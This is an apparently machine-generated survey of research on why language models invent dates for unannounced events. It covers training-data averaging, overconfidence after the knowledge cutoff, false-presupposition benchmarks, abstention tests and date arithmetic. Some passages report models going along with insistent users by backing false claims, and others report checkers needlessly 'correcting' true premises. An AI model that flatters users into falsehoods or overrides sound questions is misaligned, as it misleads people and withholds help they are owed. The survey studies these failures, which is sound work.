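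Some researchers think hallucination is impossible to eliminate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarizes a 2024 proof that every computable model gets some set of questions wrong, since one can construct such a set by choosing each correct answer to differ from the model's. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if the proof is right, developers can only manage and disclose hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed list, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

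The two sides count different things as errors. The proof allows one correct output per question, so an abstention counts as an error unless abstaining is the correct output. When no launch date has been announced, saying so is the correct output, so the proof doesn't imply that an assistant must name a date.

### Old plans in the training text

A model can also give a wrong date without guessing. When a company postpones a launch, articles about the original date stay online and end up in the training data with the later ones. Suppose 40 articles give June 10 and another 10, written after the delay, give November 3. A model that reproduced those proportions would answer June 10 four times out of five, even though its training data contained the correction. Removing false statements from the data wouldn't help much, because the 40 articles were accurate when they appeared.

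This mixture of old and new dates is a different problem from a stale answer, and *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) calls it averaging. Training usually doesn't account for when a document appeared, so the model learns from conflicting statements without any information about their order.

The Google researchers tested this on versions of T5, a model that fills in blanks. They trained one version on news from 2010 to 2018 with no dates attached, and another on the same news with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. Then they asked about jobs, sports teams and other facts that change. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated version named Janet Yellen, while the dated version correctly named Jerome Powell. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, the undated version named Theresa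 May, who took office years later. It tended to name whoever was most prominent in the news overall, regardless of the year in the question.

Labeling the text with dates helped only a little, raising the score for 2010 to 2018 from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. The model without date labels did comparatively well on facts that stay true for many years and badly on those that last less than five. A launch date that a company replaces after three months is much shorter-lived still.

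These questions were about officeholders and employers, so applying the result to postponed launches is an inference. Schedules may well be harder, because only about 3.9 percent of sentences in the news collection named a year between 2010 and 2018. A sentence like "The conference opens on June 10" is clear to someone who reads it in May of that year, but once training has dropped the publication date, the model can't tell which June it refers to. Van Adrichem's team found that base models' answers about officeholders and champions also skewed toward the past.

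If a planned event gets months of coverage and its cancellation gets only a day, the model's training data will probably contain much more text about the plan than about the cancellation. The model may then give the planned date confidently, with no sign that it is out of date.

### Confidence after the data ends

A model could still avoid many of these errors if its confidence dropped for periods that its training data doesn't cover. In an early test of this, Dhingra and colleagues wrote 86 fill-in-the-blank sentences about the future and sorted them by how often the answer should change. The location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, should never change. The city an athlete plays in changes every few years, and the host city of the NBA All-Star Game can change every year. Each answer was one of 200 US cities or 249 countries.

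The researchers didn't check the answers, which nobody knew yet. They measured how widely each model spread its probability, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy is 0 if a model puts all its probability on one of the 200 cities, and about 7.6 bits if it gives every city the same chance. A model should have low entropy for the Space Needle and higher entropy for the All-Star Game, and the difference should grow for later years.

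An ordinary T5 model, adapted for question answering, failed the test because its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, stayed low for every kind of question and every year. It was as low for next decade's host city as for the location of a landmark. In both versions trained on several years of news, uncertainty rose as the years advanced, and in the right order across the kinds of question. The version with dates did best, though its uncertainty about the locations of landmarks also rose after 2022.

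The test is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers wrote all of its questions, of which there were few, and the models were small and had no post-training as assistants. Entropy can also be high either because a model lacks the answer or because many answers are plausible. But the test separated two things that are easy to confuse: whether a model can correctly answer questions about the future, and whether its confidence reflects how likely a fact is to change.

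Later assistants often decline to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable events around the world, found that accuracy dropped for the years near and after the cutoff, and that most models declined to answer much more often. But the refusal rate varies widely between models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) locates the end of a model's training data by asking about events. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent of the questions about events after that point, while the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent. The paper attributes the differences to post-training.

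Even the 99 percent may not apply to launch dates. *LLMLagBench* excludes questions about scheduled events and others that a model could answer from general knowledge. Its questions are about surprises, for which a model has no obvious guess. When a user asks about the next phone from a company that launches phones at regular times, the model can guess a date much more easily.

When models do commit to an answer, they tend to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and compared the models' stated confidence with how often they were right. The average gap was 12 percentage points for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and almost 40 for the worst, a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. About 40 percent of the events happened, and only Claude did better than a constant forecast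 of 40 percent, though only slightly. The GPT-5.2 version's squared error was about 80 percent higher than that of the constant forecast.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) shows how abruptly a model's knowledge stops. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. On average, the models scored 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, even though the researchers had told them to ignore what they knew, and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. To stay calibrated, a model would have to lower its confidence just as sharply at its cutoff, and its ordinary prose doesn't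 show users where that cutoff is.

Post-training seems to be part of the reason assistants give these dates. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated before the reward stage of post-training and less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found that base models were better calibrated than those trained to follow instructions, whatever the chat format, and identifies post-training as the root cause. Another experiment in the paper tested the effect named in its title, asking whether a model rates an answer as more likely to be correct when it is presented as the model's own earlier reply rather than the user's suggestion. Asking an assistant whether it is sure about a date it has just given may therefore be a poor check.

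The same stage of training thus makes some assistants decline most questions about recent events and leaves them overconfident when they do answer. Declining to answer and judging confidence are separate skills, so an assistant that often declines may still give unreliable dates.

### How often does it happen?

A search of research preprints found no study that counts fabricated release, policy or event dates in current models. The search didn't cover news reports or company publications, so such a count may exist there.

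The nearest match was *DefAn* (2024), a collection of more than 75,000 prompts whose answers are names, places, dates or numbers. The models tested on it, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, did moderately well on dates and worse on other numbers. Those models are several generations old, and the collection excludes events without a date because every question has a definite answer. Cossio lists "temporal disorientation" among the types of hallucination and outdated training data among the causes, but gives no frequency.

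To measure how often assistants invent dates, researchers would need to ask about events that have no published date and record how often each assistant names a specific day or month anyway. They would also need to ask about scheduled events, because otherwise an assistant that never gives a date would get a perfect score. They would have to save the evidence available on the day of the test, since a date the assistant made up may later be officially announced.

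## Do assistants notice false assumptions in a question?

Many invented dates come from an assumption in the question. Someone who asks when a product will launch assumes that it will, and an assistant that replies with a date accepts that assumption.

### What a question takes for granted

Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, which is something the speaker treats as common knowledge without stating it. The question "What will the new tax credit pay in March?" is about an amount, but it presupposes that a new tax credit exists and that it starts by March. Rewording it as "Won't the new tax credit pay anything in March?" casts doubt on the payment but still presupposes that the credit exists. Any direct answer to the first question, such as "$200", accepts both assumptions.

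The premise that there is such a credit can be doubtful for three different reasons:

- It is false. Parliament voted the credit down.
- It is unconfirmed. A newspaper reports that the finance ministry is planning the credit, but the ministry has not confirmed it.
- The model can't check it. Parliament may have passed the credit after the model's knowledge cutoff, and nothing in the conversation settles the matter.

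Suppose a question assumes that a government credit starts in March. If the premise is false, the assistant should correct it. If it is unconfirmed, the assistant should say who reports the plan and that the government has not confirmed it. If the model can't check the premise from its training data, the assistant should search, or say that it has no record of the credit and that this may have changed. A premise can be both unconfirmed and beyond the model's cutoff. It can also be partly right. If the credit is real but starts in July, only the month is wrong.

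### From Reddit questions to generated ones

Researchers first studied questions about settled facts. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators judged each question using its most upvoted reply, and found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the questions. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" falsely presupposes that power plants store current.

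The best system without access to the replies looked up Wikipedia passages and scored 67.1 out of 100 at spotting questions with false assumptions. A system that saw only the question scored 66.9, so the passages hardly helped. People who searched the web without seeing the reply scored just 70.9. The researchers examined 44 of the errors people made and attributed about a third to ambiguity and almost a quarter to websites that contradicted each other.

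Yu and colleagues also sorted 50 of the questions by type. Most of the false presuppositions were about how something works, what it is like or what causes it. Only 6 percent were about whether a thing exists, which is the kind of false presupposition in a question about an invented product.

*(QA)²* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023) is a small dataset of 602 questions taken from Google searches. Half of the questions contain a "questionable" assumption, defined as one that is false or unverifiable, which can include a premise that nobody can verify yet.

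Popular searches and forum posts leave out most obscure subjects, so Daswani, Sawant and Kim (2024) generated the questions in *Syn-QA2* by taking true facts and swapping one name. For example, it is reasonable to ask how the actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan are related, but replacing Imran Khan with Ranbir Kapoor, another actor, makes the premise false. They made 1,812 pairs of questions that differ only in a name. A model that can't distinguish the valid questions from those with false premises scores about 50 percent.

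With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored highest on simple questions, at 62 percent, and GPT-4 scored highest on questions that combine several facts, at 67 percent. Llama 2 called nearly every question false, while two Google models tended to call questions true. Adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by about 12.5 points. KG-FPQ, another generated dataset from 2024, also contains altered versions of true facts, taken from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts).

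### Premises that are harder to catch

A model can detect some false premises only after several steps of reasoning. One of the 700 questions in *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125-kilogram freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The model has to work out that this was Rio in 2016 and then notice that no Iranian won that class. One of the four options is Hassan Yazdani, who won gold there in a lighter class. The correct option, as for every question in the dataset, is "I do not know".

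In February 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose that option for 46 percent of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro for 29 percent and GPT-4o for 23 percent. Three small open models chose it for between 5 and 19 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the plausible wrong names misled four of the six models.

When a model chose "I do not know", the researchers asked whether the reason was missing knowledge or an error in the question. Claude scored 23 percent on this follow-up, Gemini 26 percent and GPT-4o 25 percent. These figures are apparently shares of the "I do not know" answers, because GPT-4o's figure is higher than its first score. On that reading, Claude identified a false premise in only about 11 percent of all questions (0.46 × 0.23).

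The answer format doesn't explain the low scores, even though "I do not know" is an odd option for a model that knows the premise is false. When four of the models wrote out an answer with an explanation instead, Claude again scored 46 percent and the others between 18 and 22 percent. A bigger weakness is that every premise in the dataset is false. A model that always chose "I do not know" would get full marks on the first task, so the test can't measure over-rejection, the error of calling true premises false.

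The same weakness affects a German study of wording and plausibility, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025). Each of its 1,104 prompts places a politician at a rival party's conference. One is a question about whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84 percent of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16 percent and Mistral 7B in 2 percent.

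The researchers varied the grammar by using plain questions, negations and words like "possibly". GPT-4o's rejection rate stayed between 83 and 85 percent, while Llama's ranged from 9 to 21 percent. Plausibility affected GPT-4o much more than grammar did. It rejected 94 percent of the premises about unlikely activities, such as a magic show, but 74 percent of those about ordinary ones, such as a speech. It also rejected fewer premises when both parties were on the left.

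Most rumors about future events are plausible, so questions about them rarely contain the absurd premises that models catch most easily.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested newer models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They presented each claim in prompts of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. They also compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The table shows how often the answers supported true claims and opposed false ones. For GPT-5 Mini, "without" means the lowest reasoning setting.

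| Model | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% | 74.1% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% | 69.8% | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% | 77.3% | 59.7% | 66.3% |

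Reasoning helped every model with false claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on true claims, but Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7 points on true ones. Even with reasoning, the models in the study failed to challenge between 26 and 42 percent of the false claims. For the most forceful prompts, they failed to challenge between 37 and 70 percent.

### Checking assumptions one at a time

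An assistant could look for the assumptions in a question before answering it. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) used GPT-4o to break each question into small assumptions, 4.7 on average. They then searched Wikipedia for relevant sentences, and a model used them to judge each assumption. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", the method accepts that the fault is a geological feature but rejects the assumption that it can erupt. The assistant can then tell the user which assumption is wrong.

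GPT-4o's results on three datasets show how much the evidence contributes. Paid workers invented the questions in FalseQA for the dataset. Scores are percentages of correct judgments, except for CREPE, where they are F1 scores out of 100.

| What GPT-4o judged | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| The question, with sentences from the search | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
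| Each assumption, with sentences from the search | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |
| The question, with evidence that people had found | 86.0 | 74.1 | not available |

Evidence that GPT-4o wrote itself lowered the (QA)² score to 67.0. Checking the assumptions separately gave the best results of the automatic methods on CREPE and FalseQA, but not on (QA)².

The method has a built-in tendency to over-reject, because a question passes only if the model accepts every assumption. Suppose a question rests on *n* true assumptions and the model wrongly rejects each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

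probability that a sound question passes = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of true assumptions, and its errors are independent. If a question makes five assumptions, all true, the chance that the checker flags none of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. It would therefore flag about 23 percent of such questions by mistake.

Wang and Blanco's error counts are consistent with this. On FalseQA, which has equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, 87.5 percent of their best approach's errors were sound questions that it had flagged. They suspect that odd wording caused some of these errors, since the workers made sound questions by editing silly ones, for example turning "What is the length of the air?" into a question about the arm. On (QA)², flagged sound questions and missed unsound ones each made up about half of the errors.

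### What suspicion costs

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured how often a range of methods, including two from Wang and Blanco, wrongly "correct" true presuppositions. They used four datasets and several models, the most capable being Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In almost all cases, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also "corrected" more true ones.

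Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common false presuppositions are. The researchers read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13 percent. They then combined a method's score on questions with false presuppositions (*V*F) and its score on ordinary questions (*V*T), both on a scale of 1 to 5:

overall score = 0.13 × *V*F + 0.87 × *V*T

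A method that loses one point on ordinary questions has to gain about 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on the others to break even, but the scale spans only four points. By this measure, simply answering the question scored best, and first asking the model whether the question had a false assumption scored worst.

The 13 percent is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be about 8 to 21 percent, and at 21 percent the break-even gain falls to 3.8 points. The formula also treats both errors as equally serious, although a needless correction mostly wastes time, while a missed false premise can lead someone to lose money on a flight to a conference that doesn't exist. None of these studies measured the share of false premises in questions about future events, which could be much higher.

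Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking step. In questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 percent of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33 percent of the true ones, and web search barely changed this. On the generated questions from *Syn-QA2*, the model rejected 92 percent of the false presuppositions and accepted 74 percent of the true ones, or 76 percent with web search. The checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't prove. A checker like this would probably call many real products fictional if they were released after the model's cutoff, because it couldn't prove from memory that they exist.

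Telling the model to be critical has a similar effect. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B challenged none of 120 false premises from CREPE when it was asked only to answer. When the prompt added an instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of the false premises, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. For instance, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

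Wagner then added a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the question is sound. The model received the critical instruction only for the 35 percent of questions that the probe rated least likely to be sound. For comparison, a random gate selected the same number of questions. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two error rates. As with unknown product names, the sum should be about 100 percent for an assistant that can't tell the two kinds of question apart.

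| Model and policy | False premises missed | Sound questions challenged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, never told to challenge | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, always told to challenge | 26% | 57% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random gate | 74% | 20% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 58% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, never told to challenge | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, always told to challenge | 24% | 78% | 102% |
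| Qwen 2.5 7B, random gate | 73% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 59% | 16% | 75% |

Instructing Qwen to challenge false premises made it challenge more often, but it did not get better at telling false premises from true ones. The probe did help with this, though both models still missed more than half of the false premises. Many of the challenges were also wrong in substance. An automatic check confirmed only 53 percent of Llama's explicit challenges as correct.

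A model can err just as badly by accepting false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist, but needlessly refused only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions. Testing it only on answerable questions would not have revealed this problem.

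### Accepting a premise against better knowledge

A model sometimes accepts a false premise even though it has the fact that refutes it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, presenting a falsehood about each in five ways. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal activity while its output repeated the falsehood. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

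*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) found a related gap using more than 60,000 invented names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". The researchers asked models whether each thing existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did, such as when it was first introduced. They counted every answer that didn't abstain as a hallucination. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed to abstain on invented events, works and places 5 percent of the time when asked whether they existed and 56 percent of the time when asked for a date. At the medium setting, the date figure fell to 38 percent.

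The gap does not appear in every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 29 percent of the existence questions and 33 percent of the date questions about the same kinds of names. Llama 3.1 8B did better on the date questions, failing on 1 percent of them, compared with 7 percent of the existence questions.

One explanation for such failures is that assistants tend to go along with the user. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models agreed more often as the prompt became more insistent, whether the claim was true or false. They also read the reasoning behind 240 answers that supported false claims. In 57 percent of them the model had expressed doubt, and in 43 percent it had picked supportive evidence or misrepresented facts. But the two strongest kinds of prompt asked for a report or article supporting the claim, so a model that complied may have been following the assignment rather than accepting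 the premise. Agreeableness also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o accepted more speeches than magic shows, since the user seemed equally sure of both.

The form of the question also matters. Minerva-7B was wrong about 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed the falsehood, but wrong about only 3 in another framing, which the paper labels "false premise". Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the facts were the same. But asking directly about the premise is not always better. Daswani and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 89 percent of their simple questions, half of which had false premises, but was right only 60 percent of the time when asked whether such a question contained a false assumption. They suspect this is because models see few questions about questions in training.

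Missing knowledge explains much of the rest. GPT-4o's score on (QA)² rose by almost 14 points when people supplied the evidence, which would not have happened if its only problem had been failing to use facts it already had. Wagner's probe also suggests that models' hidden knowledge has limits. He measured the chance that a signal rates a randomly chosen false-premise question as more doubtful than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the CREPE questions, the models' confidence in their answers scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and their replies when asked about the premise scored between 0.43 and 0.67. Signals from inside the models reached 0.69 to 0.78, so the models had more information than their answers showed, but far from enough to settle every case.

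For future events, the main problem is likely to be missing knowledge. A model trained until August hasn't learned any later news, so neither better wording nor less agreeable training would supply the fact that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Rumors are not false premises

Most of these datasets exclude undecided premises by design. Shafiei and colleagues wanted premises that stay false, and they criticize (QA)² for including questions such as "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" The premise may be false today and true next month, which makes the question unsuitable for their test, but this is the kind of question people ask about future events.

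The lack of any mention of something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Daswani and colleagues point out that people seldom write down that a thing does not exist or did not happen, so annotators often have to infer it from the lack of any mention. Explicit denials are even rarer for future events, since companies don't deny every rumor. *PhantomBench* treats a name as nonexistent if it never appears in a large collection of text that ends in 2023. This method works well enough for "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", but it would also label GPT-6.2 Astra nonexistent, even if it were released after 2023.

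The scoring would also need to change. Suppose a user asks when OpenAI will preview a model that only a newspaper has reported, and the assistant replies that the newspaper expects the preview within days but OpenAI has not confirmed it. That is a good answer, but it neither accepts nor rejects the premise. A grader with only the labels "true premise" and "false premise" could not classify this answer properly, and might mark it down as a needless correction if the preview later went ahead.

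The percentages also do not apply directly to the assistants people use now, because the newest widely used commercial model in these studies is Gemini 3 Flash, and most of the others are small or several generations old. The effect of plausibility and the trade-off between the two errors are more likely to persist, because they have appeared in different kinds of tests and have obvious causes.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained from answering questions about invented names and real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare names, but only 0.32 with the rate for common names. A product launched last month is even rarer in a model's training data, so the model will probably treat it much like an invented one.

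## What do tests of time-sensitive answers show?

To answer a question about a future event, an assistant has to know what has changed recently, recognize when nobody knows the answer yet, and calculate with dates. Some questions also require it to answer as of an earlier date, or to pick the law that was in force at the time. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model that does well on one test can do badly on another.

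### Keeping up with change

FreshQA, a set of 600 handwritten questions, is an early test of whether models' answers are up to date. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the questions by how long their answers stay correct. The table gives one question of each type and GPT-4's score in April 2023. The model had the current date but no web search, and its training data ended in 2021.

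| Type | Sample question | Answer in 2023 | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi | 64.3% |
| Slow-changing (over several years) | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five | 4.0% |
| Fast-changing (within a year) | Which game won the Spiel des Jahres, a board game award, most recently? | Dorfromantik | 12.0% |
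| False premise | In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | He was not allowed to play | 33.9% |

These scores come from strict grading, which marks a whole response wrong for one false or outdated detail. Relaxed grading requires only the main answer to be right. GPT-4 scored 28.6 percent overall under the strict rule and 46.4 percent under the relaxed one. Adding search results to the prompt raised its strict score to 75.6 percent. These results are dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old.

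A model can also pass by luck. At the time of the paper, the series *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from old knowledge.

Each FreshQA question has a date for its next review, and its label can change from one type to another. For example, in 2023 the question of how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise, but it would become a fast-changing question if he remarried.

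The time-sensitive questions are mostly about the latest event of some kind, not the next one. They test whether a model's answers are out of date, so a high score is little evidence of how the model handles events that haven't happened yet.

### Recognizing that no answer exists yet

GPT-4 refused 60 percent of FreshQA's fast-changing questions, and the graders gave it no credit for refusing. By contrast, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits models for abstaining when they should, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets.

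Two of its six categories concern time. "Stale" questions are about events after the model's training, such as the current audience score of a television series. The researchers found some of these by selecting the FreshQA questions whose listed answers changed between October and December 2024. "Answer unknown" covers questions that nobody can answer yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics.

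A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators 88 percent of the time. For questions whose answers change with time, a response counts as an abstention if it contains either a statement that the tested model lacks current information or an approximate answer with a disclaimer about that model's knowledge cutoff.

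The same response can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model replies that Tesla offers four vehicle models as of its knowledge cutoff, but the number has since risen to five. FreshQA's graders would mark this wrong because the number is out of date, while the *AbstentionBench* judge should accept it as an abstention. The judge's rule is too lenient for launch dates, because "October 14, but my information may be out of date" would probably pass even if the model had made the date up.

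The main score is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. Llama 3.1 8B, which also served as the judge, had a recall of 95 percent on stale questions and 79 percent on unknown answers. On a smaller version of the test, with 100 questions per dataset, its recall was 74 and 83 percent, so the result for stale questions depends heavily on which questions are selected. Across all 20 datasets, Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71 percent, followed by GPT-4o at 69 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the leading models handled unknown answers better than the other categories.

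Their best-known finding is that training a model to reason made it abstain less. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them:

| Model | Correct answers | Recall for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

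Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other, so the paper reports an average drop of 24. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that training with rewards for verifiably correct answers taught the models to be definite.

These averages cover every category, including math problems with missing information, so the drop for questions about the future may be larger or smaller. The finding also may not hold for newer models. In Jung and Gonen's later test with invented names, GPT-OSS 20B abstained more often when it reasoned for longer.

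The question about the 2050 Olympics comes from an older dataset, Known-Unknown Questions. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 3,437 questions without a definite answer and matched them with about as many answerable ones. The first group includes 659 "future unknown" questions, such as which stock will perform best over the next ten years. The researchers automatically checked whether each response contained or resembled a phrase from a list of phrases expressing uncertainty.

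They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged questions that really have no answer, with recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Across all categories, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.76 and GPT-3.5 had 0.75. These are only moderately better than the 0.67 a program would get by calling every question unknown, with a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1.

*MINED*, by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), tests models that read images as well as text. To create questions about the future, the researchers took the last known fact about a person or organization and moved the date forward by some years. One question shows a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi and asks which club he will play for in 2075. A response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on these questions and GPT-4.1 scored 91 percent, while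 three small models from 2023 scored between 44 and 70 percent.

High scores like these are less reassuring than they look, because a question about who will play for which club in 2075 is obviously unanswerable. Users ask about next month or next year, when some events have official dates and others don't. A model that declined every question about where a future Olympics will be held would be right to do so for 2050 but wrong for 2032, which Brisbane is due to host. Neither the future category of Known-Unknown Questions nor that of *MINED* includes scheduled events to check for this error.

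### Calculating with dates

*Test of Time* (2024) measures how well models reason about time on questions with definite answers. One part covers arithmetic, including durations, schedules and time zones. For example, a question might ask for the date 45 days after March 20. The other part, called semantic, covers the order of events. A question might list when several people held an office and ask who held it first.

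*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) reran *Test of Time* on several small models, and their scores varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.9 percent, GPT-5 nano 32.0 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 5.5 percent. Some of the low scores reflect the format of the answers as well as the reasoning, because the official scoring program can't read some answers and marks them wrong.

The same study introduced its own test, CivilTime-Bench, on which the two commercial models ranked in the opposite order. Its questions cover the irregularities of clocks and calendars. For example, when daylight saving time begins, clocks go from 1:59 a.m. straight to 3:00 a.m. A program standardizes the format of each answer, which must then match the expected answer exactly. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5 nano scored 73.2 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8 percent.

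Skill at one kind of date problem doesn't transfer well to another. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, 2026) trained six models on parts of *Test of Time* and another test, TRAM. The models improved by 7 to 23 percentage points on the part they had trained on, but their scores on the matching part of the other test changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. The researchers also rated how much each question required different abilities, and found that performance depended more on general knowledge than on quantitative or logical reasoning.

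If skill at one kind of date arithmetic barely transfers to another, it is unlikely to show whether a model will abstain when it should. *MINED* tested the same models on date calculation and on abstention, so the two can be compared directly. Each calculation question gives the date of one event and the number of days to another, and the model has to work out the second date and use it to answer.

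| Model | Calculating with dates | Questions about unknowable future dates |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 8B | 7.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 14.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi-Latest | 42.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% | 97.1% |

Across the 15 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two scores is 0.38, but it drops to 0.07 without three models released in 2023 that did badly on both. The near-perfect scores of some small models may partly reflect a tendency to refuse questions, since Qwen2-VL answered only 16 percent of the questions about current facts correctly.

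It makes sense that these abilities are separate. There are 86 days from December 5, 2026 to March 1, 2027 whether OpenAI published the March date or a forum user made it up, so a model can do the subtraction correctly without being able to tell where the date came from.

### Keeping to a stated date

Another group of tests gives the model an earlier date and tells it to answer as if it knew of nothing after that date. Using later knowledge anyway is called temporal leakage. These tests matter for questions about the future because researchers might want to know how a current model would have answered in the past, for example about a launch the company had not yet announced.

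Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the language technology conference EACL. In one of its four tasks, the researchers first check that a model knows the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a disaster. They then ask the model for that date while telling it that today is a week, a month or a year before the event. The only acceptable response is to abstain, so they count an answer that gives the date as leakage.

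The paper's example shows how easily such a test goes wrong. It sets "today" to January 28, 2012 and asks when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. That happened on January 13, so giving the correct date would not be leakage. Even with an earlier "today", the wording would be odd, because the question describes the accident and its 32 deaths as past events.

The table shows how often three models from 2024 leaked the date, first when given only the assumed date and then when also told not to use later information.

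| Model | One week before, date only | One year before, date only | One week before, with instruction | One year before, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 12.1% | 38.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 27.9% | 26.7% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 86.1% | 97.7% | 71.7% |

Leakage was worst when the event was close to the assumed date. This is a problem for replaying product news, because a launch's status can change within a week.

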